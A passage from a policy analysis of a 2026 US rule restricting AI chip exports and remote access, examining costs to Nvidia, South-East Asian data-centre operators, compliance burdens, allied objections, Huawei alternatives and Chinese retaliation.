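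Some AI developers that favour tighter controls have a commercial interest in them. Anthropic, which wants to block China's access to foreign data centres, competes with Chinese developers and buys a great deal of compute. While chips are scarce, blocking a sale to a rival holds that rival back and leaves more chips for other buyers.

### Whether lost sales reduce research

The industry argues that chip companies pay for research out of revenue, most of which they earn abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) puts overseas markets at more than 80% of US chip sales and calls the link between sales and research a "virtuous innovation cycle", a phrase from the Boston Consulting Group. The association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Semiconductor Manufacturing IFR* (2024) adds that China accounted for 35% of US chip sales in 2022.

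But these figures cover all chips, including those in phones and cars, and most chips are outside the AI controls. The figures show how much the industry depends on exports, but not how far research spending falls when BIS blocks a sale, so the argument remains an assertion for AI chips.

If Nvidia lost some revenue, it could keep its research budget intact by buying back fewer shares. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through share purchases and dividends, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Reports 103 Percent Revenue Surge for Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That was about two and a half times its expected operating expenses for the following quarter, which cover research, sales and administration but not the cost of making chips. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* puts those expenses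 at about $11 billion.

But a smaller chip company may have no such surplus. Even a rich company decides which projects to fund partly by how many customers it expects, so a permanently smaller market could make some projects not worth starting. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI chips.

#### How much revenue is at stake

Estimates of Nvidia's revenue from South-East Asia can be misleading when they rely on billing records. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Q3 Sales Hit $115.8B* says that more than $100 billion of sales, close to half the company's total, went through its Singapore subsidiary last year. But Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that only a small volume of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore enters the country.

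The Jefferies forecast of a $44 billion to $62 billion loss next year is more useful. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the current quarter, so at that pace the loss would be between 8% and 12% of annual revenue. Direct sales to China matter much less. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia interim CEO insists it’s ‘business as usual’ after Jensen Huang’s departure* reports that Nvidia told investors its outlook assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China. That assumption presumably does not cover sales of chips to a Malaysian operator for a Chinese tenant, which are the sales the new rule threatens.

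### If another buyer is waiting

A blocked sale costs a chip maker little if somebody else takes the chip at the same price. If nobody does, and the company avoids making the chip, it loses the gross profit:

lost gross profit = value of blocked sales × share with no other buyer × gross margin

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% last quarter. The table takes the two ends of the Jefferies range as the value of the blocked sales.

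| Share with no other buyer | $44 billion blocked | $62 billion blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | $8 billion | $12 billion |
| Half | $16 billion | $23 billion |
| All | $33 billion | $46 billion |

The worst-case cost is about equal to Nvidia's operating expenses for a year, so the argument about research would deserve more weight if there were a glut of chips.

For now the market looks close to the top row, with chips scarce. Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to 75% the day after BIS released the rule, and PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reports that the company expects strong demand through 2028. Nvidia had an incentive to sound confident because it had lost its chief executive five days earlier, but BIS also treats the chips as scarce. Its January 2026 policy on sales to China requires exporters to show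 that those sales won't take supply from American customers.

The shortage may not last. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* mentions that the global AI export cycle is expected to cool in 2027. Industry analyst Xiang Ligang argues in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, published by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, that the next round of chip orders depends on what customers earn from AI once their data centres are running. The newspaper has an interest in predicting trouble for Nvidia, but the reasoning is sound.

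Even when chips are scarce, makers can lose money on a chip designed for a single market if sales to that market are restricted. In 2025, the US government restricted Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, which had been designed for China, and the two companies had to write down billions of dollars of inventory.

In the longer term, blocked customers may switch to other suppliers and stay with them. Janet Egan warns in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) that relying too heavily on restrictions could encourage rival supply chains. Rival suppliers have little to sell at present, so Nvidia is unlikely to lose many customers soon, but the risk grows if Huawei overcomes its shortage of memory chips.

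### Debt, delay and the ten-week margin

Data-centre operators have less protection than chip makers, because many of them depend on Chinese tenants. The investment bank Natixis estimates that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. That estimate counts sites with known Chinese owners or tenants, and it rises to 63% if every unknown tenant is assumed to be Chinese. Both figures include ordinary servers that the chip rules don't cover, so neither measures the income at risk. Two operators, DayOne and Bridge, together hold 35% of the capacity, and ByteDance is reportedly the largest tenant of each.

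Debt makes losing a tenant much more dangerous. Natixis cites a cost model from the data-centre company American Compute, in which a mostly debt-funded cluster of B200 chips has to be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. A cluster that is otherwise fully rented can therefore stand idle for only about ten weeks a year.

Licence reviews can take much longer than that. Koren and Luck, in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, surveyed American technology exporters for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They found that 56% faced average reviews of more than 180 days, and 78% said reviews had grown longer over the past year. The survey sample leans towards semiconductor exports, and exporters with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. BIS's average across all its applications in fiscal year 2023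 was 38 days.

An operator that has to suspend its only tenant during a six-month review would lose money for the year. Waiting for new chips costs less because the operator may not have borrowed for them yet, but it still has to pay for the building and the power connection.

Uncertainty has already disrupted lending and shipments. Natixis reports that while lenders considered the rule, they froze a $480 million loan for Nvidia hardware that ByteDance uses. Nvidia told partners in South-East Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Such a suspension also delays operators whose customers are all local.

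Unclear drafting adds to the problem. Katten point out that the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, but its introduction says that operators serving them need a licence after 90 days. If an operator's tenant is a large Chinese shopping site, the operator and its bank can't tell which statement to plan for.

Most of the larger claims about investment are forecasts that brokers and banks made within days of the announcement, and these differ on how severe the effect will be. A Macquarie analyst expects a "slowdown, not a halt", according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*.

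### Paperwork for companies with no Chinese customers

The law firm Holland & Knight describes the rule as a "significant new compliance burden" across the chip and AI industries. Law firms have an interest in saying this because they sell compliance advice, but the list of compliance tasks is long even for a company that has never dealt with China.

Suppose a Danish cloud provider rents 500 H100s to hospitals. It couldn't reach the 12 million TPP threshold even if every customer were Chinese. Its supplier still has to ask who owns the provider's customers and, according to Jones Day, has to send the provider a notice about the licence requirement even when no licence is needed. The supplier could reasonably rely mainly on the provider's small size in its checks, but it would have to confirm that the site isn't linked to others.

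Suppliers must report monthly to BIS on sales to American buyers in the five countries with new licence requirements. If an American bank bought one eight-chip server for its Singapore office on Monday 30 November, the supplier would have to report the sale the following day.

Lenders may add requirements too. Katten advises them to include export controls in their credit checks and to treat violations as a possible default, which would affect borrowers in Europe as well as Malaysia. Besides its limit on Chinese customers, Nvidia has also added a requirement that companies join its chip-tracking system if they want to remain official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

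BIS's forecast of about a hundred extra licence applications a year does not include any of this work. Much of the work costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Suppose two compliance staff and a subscription to an ownership database cost $500,000 a year, and a provider rents out all its H100s at $2 an hour.

| H100s | Annual revenue | Compliance as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $8.8 million | 5.7% |
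| 5,000 | $88 million | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | $876 million | 0.06% |

A provider with 50,000 chips would probably have more customers and spend more than $500,000, but not a hundred times as much. The largest cloud companies also already have export lawyers, so it is hard to avoid giving them the same advantage here that critics saw in BIS's advance-approval programme.

### Small firms, universities and start-ups

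Natixis expects American cloud giants such as Google and Amazon to gain as tenants in South-East Asia move to them. The Singaporean bank DBS expects non-US cloud operators to be affected most. The data-centre landlord Digital Realty, which has 50 megawatts to let in Singapore and more applicants than space, said it may favour tenants that can import chips more easily. A Singaporean start-up waiting for a licence would then be at a disadvantage in getting both chips and space to house them. Keppel, another operator there, expects little effect because American cloud companies have taken most of its space.

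Some of the losses will reach American investors, however. US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest data-centre operators. All four operators are weighing sales this year, and Natixis thinks buyers will pay less for those with large Chinese tenants.

Universities in the five countries now need a licence even for small orders. A Malaysian university can avoid applying for one by renting from an American cloud provider. This is convenient for a short project, but over several years it can cost more than owning a server.

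The rule also affects chip designers, because factories now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer as "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight note that designers headquartered in Israel and some other countries can't qualify as authorized and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status. A young chip company with one product and a few months of cash could find this disruption harder to survive than Nvidia would find any loss it faces.

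Start-ups that only rent chips may benefit for a while if Chinese tenants leave South-East Asia, because operators will be left with idle machines and debts to pay. In Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom*, Charu Chanana of the investment bank Saxo predicts lower utilisation and pressure on prices for operators that rely on Chinese customers. A software company in Jakarta could then rent the same chips for less, until operators respond by building fewer clusters.

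## Effects on allied and host countries

The United States writes chip rules for its own security, but many of the effects fall on other countries. Allied governments have objected mostly to unequal treatment and frequent rule changes. Malaysia's government has promised to comply with the November 2026 rule while trying to protect an industry that has brought in a large share of the country's recent investment.

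### Europe's objection to the country groups

The AI Diffusion Rule divided the European Union by including ten members among its eighteen favoured partners and leaving out the other seventeen. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips debate with the Commission* (2025), those left out were Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, the three Baltic states, Romania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Portugal, Austria and Luxembourg. Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) pointed out in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that these included every country that has joined the EU since 2004. Fourteen of the seventeen belong to NATO. Israel, another close US partner, was also left out.

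The European Commission protested the same day in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, which described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Poland's digital ministry called the decision incomprehensible and promised to seek equal treatment for all EU members, according to Telegraf.news' *США ограничили экспорт чипов ИИ в Польшу и Литву* (2025).

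The complaint was partly about status and partly practical. Goods normally move between EU countries without a licence. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company moving a large cluster of H100s from Berlin to Warsaw would have been re-exporting it to a country with a limit. Members of the European Parliament argued that this threatened the single market and the EU's common approach to AI. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the rule could derail plans to train models on European supercomputers.

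When the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, BIS cited damage to diplomatic relations as one reason, saying the rule downgraded dozens of countries "to second-tier status". The allies' protests probably contributed to the decision. But American companies were also lobbying against the rule, and the new administration had little attachment to its predecessor's policy, so it's hard to tell how much the protests mattered.

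Events in March 2026 suggest that allied opinion did not firmly constrain US policy. The Commerce Department considered requiring buyers of 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips in one country to invest in American AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Smaller buyers could have faced inspections by US officials. In Poland, which wanted to install tens of thousands of AI chips under an EU programme, Rzeczpospolita's *Waszyngton znów zablokuje polskie AI?* concluded that the relief of the previous May had been premature. The department withdrew the draft terms that month.

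Companies planning a data centre in Poland faced a national limit in January 2025, no enforcement of that limit from May, a draft with different conditions in March 2026, and a rule in November 2026 that requires no licence for Poland as a destination. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, argues in Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* that companies make billion-dollar investments because they expect US policy to be coherent, and that it no longer is. The November rule treats Poland and Germany alike, which removes the objection that US rules divide the EU's single market, but companies in both countries still have little assurance about the next rule.

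### Malaysia's exposure

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment the government approved, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). Only 55 of the 117 approved projects were running by November, so much of the industry is still planned or under construction.

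The Straits Times' *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* attributes part of South-east Asia's appeal to its neutrality. Data centres there could use American chips to serve Chinese demand. The remote access rule targets that arrangement.

Nobody knows exactly how much of Malaysia's data-centre capacity depends on Chinese tenants. By June, data centres had signed agreements for 8.4 gigawatts of power, about 30% of it linked to American companies, and The Business Times reports that the other users are "less clear". The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, says the large cloud companies in Malaysia are mostly western. The trade ministry can't settle the question because operators had given it no details about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators had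 never had to disclose their customers, and most had promised them confidentiality.

Investors reacted before anyone had better information. On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, shares in MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35% and those in Critical Holdings by as much as 19.51%, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). These figures are based on the day's lowest prices, not closing prices, and are a better measure of investors' fear than of actual damage.

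The forecast damage to Malaysia's economy as a whole is small. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, the Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that, in the worst case, a six-month disruption to data centres combined with the postponement of a quarter of current construction would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The economy grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. The losses would be much more concentrated in Johor. A property consultant told The Straits Times, in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026), that capital there "has not fled the market" but has become more selective.

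American companies may replace some of the lost demand. The investment bank Kenanga expects little effect on the builders it follows, because most of their clients are firms such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). Malaysia could then keep most of its construction jobs but become more dependent on American companies.

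#### Compliance and disclosure

Malaysia's government chose to comply almost immediately. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data-centre operators should follow the US rules, and a week later Amir said "We will comply". The government also acted on the Megaspeed blacklisting, although it had to correct BIS on one point. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that one of the three companies BIS had listed under Malaysia was Indonesian.

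Malaysia had started tightening its own controls earlier. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for the movement of American AI chips, while facing a 25% US tariff and American warnings about goods passing through third countries (Wong, *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*). On 12 November 2026, four days before BIS released its rule, Johari announced that the law would make data centres disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use.

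According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), the minister, Johari, said on 12 November that some tenants had imported chips and later re-exported them. Six days later, however, Johari said that the government had not yet seen documents showing this. Better records would help establish whether tenants did re-export chips.

The disclosure plan leaves out some of the information BIS would need. BIS could tell little about computing power from a chip count without the model, because 700 H100s are below the remote access threshold while 700 B300s are more than three times over it. Johari has not said whether operators must report models or serial numbers. The ministry says it will collect customer information.

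The requirement will apply only to GPUs under US export controls. So when BIS changes its list of controlled chips, it will also change what Malaysian companies have to tell their own government.

### Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

The five countries that BIS singled out for licences hold about 7% to 9% of the world's operating data-centre capacity, but they stand to lose quite different things.

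Singapore already has about 1.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in more than 70 facilities, and little room to grow. Analysts at the brokerage CGS International think its next round of construction could be delayed. The government has avoided a public quarrel and is discussing the rule's scope with US officials. According to EconoTimes, it is also exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, which might mean some form of approval that removes the need for individual licences.

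In Indonesia, the risk is mostly to planned growth. The country had about 274 megawatts of data-centre capacity in late 2025 and wants more than 2,000 by 2029. If non-American buyers have to wait months for chips, Indonesia could have trouble meeting that target even with enough land and power. In Thailand, analysts expect less demand for colocation, since data centres that serve Chinese technology companies may no longer get the chips those customers want.

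Brazil is the only one of the five outside South-East Asia. In July 2025 Egan recommended a tailored partnership with Brazil to draw it closer to the United States. Sixteen months later BIS put Brazil on a list of countries with a high risk of diversion. A partnership could coexist with the listing if BIS approves Brazilian applications quickly, but the listing does little to help American diplomats promote one.

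### Whose law applies in Johor

The hypothetical data centre in Johor is on Malaysian land, and its servers are owned by a Japanese company and run by a Singaporean one. Even if all three governments allowed it to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer, it would still need permission from BIS. The sovereignty objection to the remote access rule is that American officials, whom Malaysians don't elect, decide which customers a business in Malaysia may serve.

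The American exemption from the five-country licences strengthens the objection, because the US government is favouring its companies in other countries rather than at home, where governments often do so.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. China's own October 2025 controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, similarly covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials.

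The usual reply is that nobody has to buy American chips, and that buyers accept the conditions attached to them. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* quotes Johari making this argument to Malaysian journalists: "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip." Such conditions are also not new, since BIS was already restricting the remote use of some exported computers in 2009.

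Buyers' consent is a good justification for conditions on chips they have yet to order. It is much weaker for a Singaporean provider that bought H100s in 2024, when BIS's published opinion was that renting them out needed no licence, because that provider never agreed to the new condition. Consent also means less when a buyer has no comparable alternative. A fairer rule might have exempted existing contracts for longer than 90 days, though Chinese customers could have used the extra time to train more models.

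Johari wants the United States to check buyers itself and tell Malaysia which companies plan to import US chips, so that Malaysian officials can monitor them. Malaysia has therefore asked for less than a veto, and BIS could agree to the request without giving up any control.

### Would host countries turn to Chinese suppliers?

Critics of the controls warn that restricted countries will buy from China instead. The warning depends on China having something to sell them.

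The Chinese company Huawei makes the most likely alternative to Nvidia's chips, but it can't meet demand at home. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that the company had no plan for full international expansion and was supplying limited volumes to some countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports. Each does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100. If Huawei exported 5% of them, all its foreign customers together would receive the equivalent of about 19,000 H100s, well under half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a single country by default.

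Huawei plans to release a better chip, the Ascend 960DT, in early 2027. It should perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly the same as Nvidia's H200 of 2023. (Tom's Hardware lists the H200 at twice that speed, apparently using Nvidia's more generous advertised figure.) A chip this fast would be useful to a government ministry running a chatbot, but not very attractive to a cloud company whose competitors have newer Nvidia hardware.

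The United States has also made buying from Huawei risky. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break US rules, so a country that chooses them must consider what it might lose. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that Malaysia was still considering Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project. The project is worth less than 2% of the data-centre and cloud investment that Malaysia approved in nine months, much of which depends on American chips or companies.

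#### Buying answers from Guangxi

Chinese companies can also sell computing services without exporting any chips. In July 2026 Runjian, a company in Guangxi, southern China, launched what it calls a "token factory", which runs AI models in the city of Nanning and sells the output to customers abroad. In *Can China's "token factories" ease Southeast Asia's compute squeeze?*, an article from the state-run China Economic Net, Fu (2026) reports that Runjian signed agreements with Indonesian and Malaysian partners and has a dedicated data line to South-East Asia.

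A company in Jakarta that uses AI models run in China needs no licence to import chips and no data centre to house them. Chinese models are also cheap. But the company's requests may contain customers' data, and more governments are requiring companies to keep data at home. Runjian, a Chinese provider, is working on encryption that would let it process a request without being able to read it. It also has to find chips to serve foreign customers while Chinese developers are short of them.

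#### National plans

Several countries want their own AI computing facilities so that their data stays within their borders. Indonesia's Indosat has a $200 million project, and YTL in Malaysia, Singtel in Singapore and FPT in Vietnam also have projects. These projects give the countries more control over their data but not over their supply of chips, because all four depend on hardware that the United States controls.

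| Possible shift away from US supply | What has happened | What is planned or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips in Malaysia | The government has considered them for one project | A purchase |
| Huawei chips in Latin America | A Huawei executive said in Rio de Janeiro that the company was considering it, as Patrick (2026) reports in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* | Deployment, perhaps in Brazil |
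| AI services run in China | Runjian has launched one and signed agreements | Use on a large scale |
| National AI facilities | Companies have begun projects that rely on US-controlled chips | Less dependence on foreign suppliers |
| Separate American and Chinese technology markets | Chinese developers increasingly use Huawei chips at home | A similar split in other countries |

So far, there is little evidence of host countries switching to Chinese hardware. In the next year or two, the November rule will probably push Malaysia towards American cloud companies more than towards Huawei. The risk of switching is more serious in the longer term. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* describes a government-backed campaign to export Chinese technology, with Huawei exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. If Huawei solves its production problems,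 countries that have spent years worrying about American licences will have a reason to consider its chips.

### China's response and its leverage

After asking for talks, China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that it would take countermeasures "if the US side persists", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen two days later, and CNA reported that China's official account of the meeting did not mention chips.

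China's best-tested means of retaliation is to restrict minerals. On 9 October 2025, ten days after a US measure on subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, China announced rare earth controls, and Trump threatened new tariffs of 100%. By 30 October, about a month after the US measure began, the two governments had agreed to suspend both measures and Trump had halved a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to Reporter.gr's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία με ερωτηματικά*.

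That precedent makes the threat credible. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027. Mary Lovely of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a think tank, suggests in Arab News' *US, China buy time with trade truce as pressure builds* that American officials wanted a short extension because they were anxious about deliveries of rare earth magnets. China had also suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. That suspension was due to expire in late November.

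China has reasons to hold back, however. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that officials in Beijing see Trump as their best protection against further controls, and that restricting rare earths again would wreck the truce. Retaliation could also hurt manufacturers in Japan and Europe and give their governments more reason to cooperate with the United States. In November, Trump was already promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce dependence on any single foreign supplier of minerals.

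Host countries could lose out even if the United States and China reach a deal. The truce ends about five weeks before the February deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese customers. If a Malaysian operator drops its largest tenant in January and the United States then suspends the rule in return for rare earths, the operator will have given up that income unnecessarily.

### Acting alone or with allies

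The United States can act alone on AI chips because its export law covers nearly all the leading ones, wherever they are made. It has less control over chipmaking equipment, where Dutch and Japanese companies are important suppliers. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* notes that the Biden administration coordinated its October 2022 controls with the Netherlands and Japan. Some senators now want to compel those allies to match US restrictions on equipment, according to Global News.

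For rented computing, allies could contribute most through information and enforcement. BIS can stop a shipment to Johor without Malaysia's help, but only Malaysia can require every data centre there to open its records. The sharp fall in China's server imports after Malaysia introduced its own permits suggests that a host government's rules can make a large difference. To turn the remote access rule into a shared one, each partner would have to:

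- control the same chips and use the same threshold of computing power
- give its officials legal power over rentals, which an export law written for goods may not provide
- agree on which companies to restrict, including whether to judge them by their headquarters
- require customer checks, and share enough of the results to detect a company that splits its demand between countries
- enforce the rule against its own providers.

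The third condition may be the most politically difficult. A government that trades heavily with China might accept limits on military users but not on every company with a Chinese parent.

In 2026 the United States made some diplomatic progress with allies but reached no agreement of this kind. Its main forum is Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, considers the group the best available forum of its kind, but reports criticism that it is non-binding, lacks focus, and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

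A smaller group went further on 15 November, when the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed on a broad definition of sensitive technology and reaffirmed cooperation on enforcing their "respective policies" to protect it, which leaves each government with its own rules. They also plan five working groups, including one on security and resilience, but the declaration contains no common chip threshold, licensing policy or customer check.

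The next day, BIS released a rule that requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to most buyers in Singapore. Because the United States acted alone, the rule could take effect three days after its release, whereas ten governments might have needed years to agree on one. But it showed Singapore that signing a declaration with the United States didn't protect it from being labelled a diversion risk.

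A practical bargain would be for host countries to improve local enforcement in return for easier access. Singapore or Malaysia could require customer checks and share the results, and BIS could exempt the local companies that pass them, much as it did for approved companies in the UAE. Singapore's talks on trusted access could lead to something like this. Malaysia's government doesn't expect to put its data-centre bill before parliament until 2027, so BIS will probably have to judge the first Malaysian applications without it.
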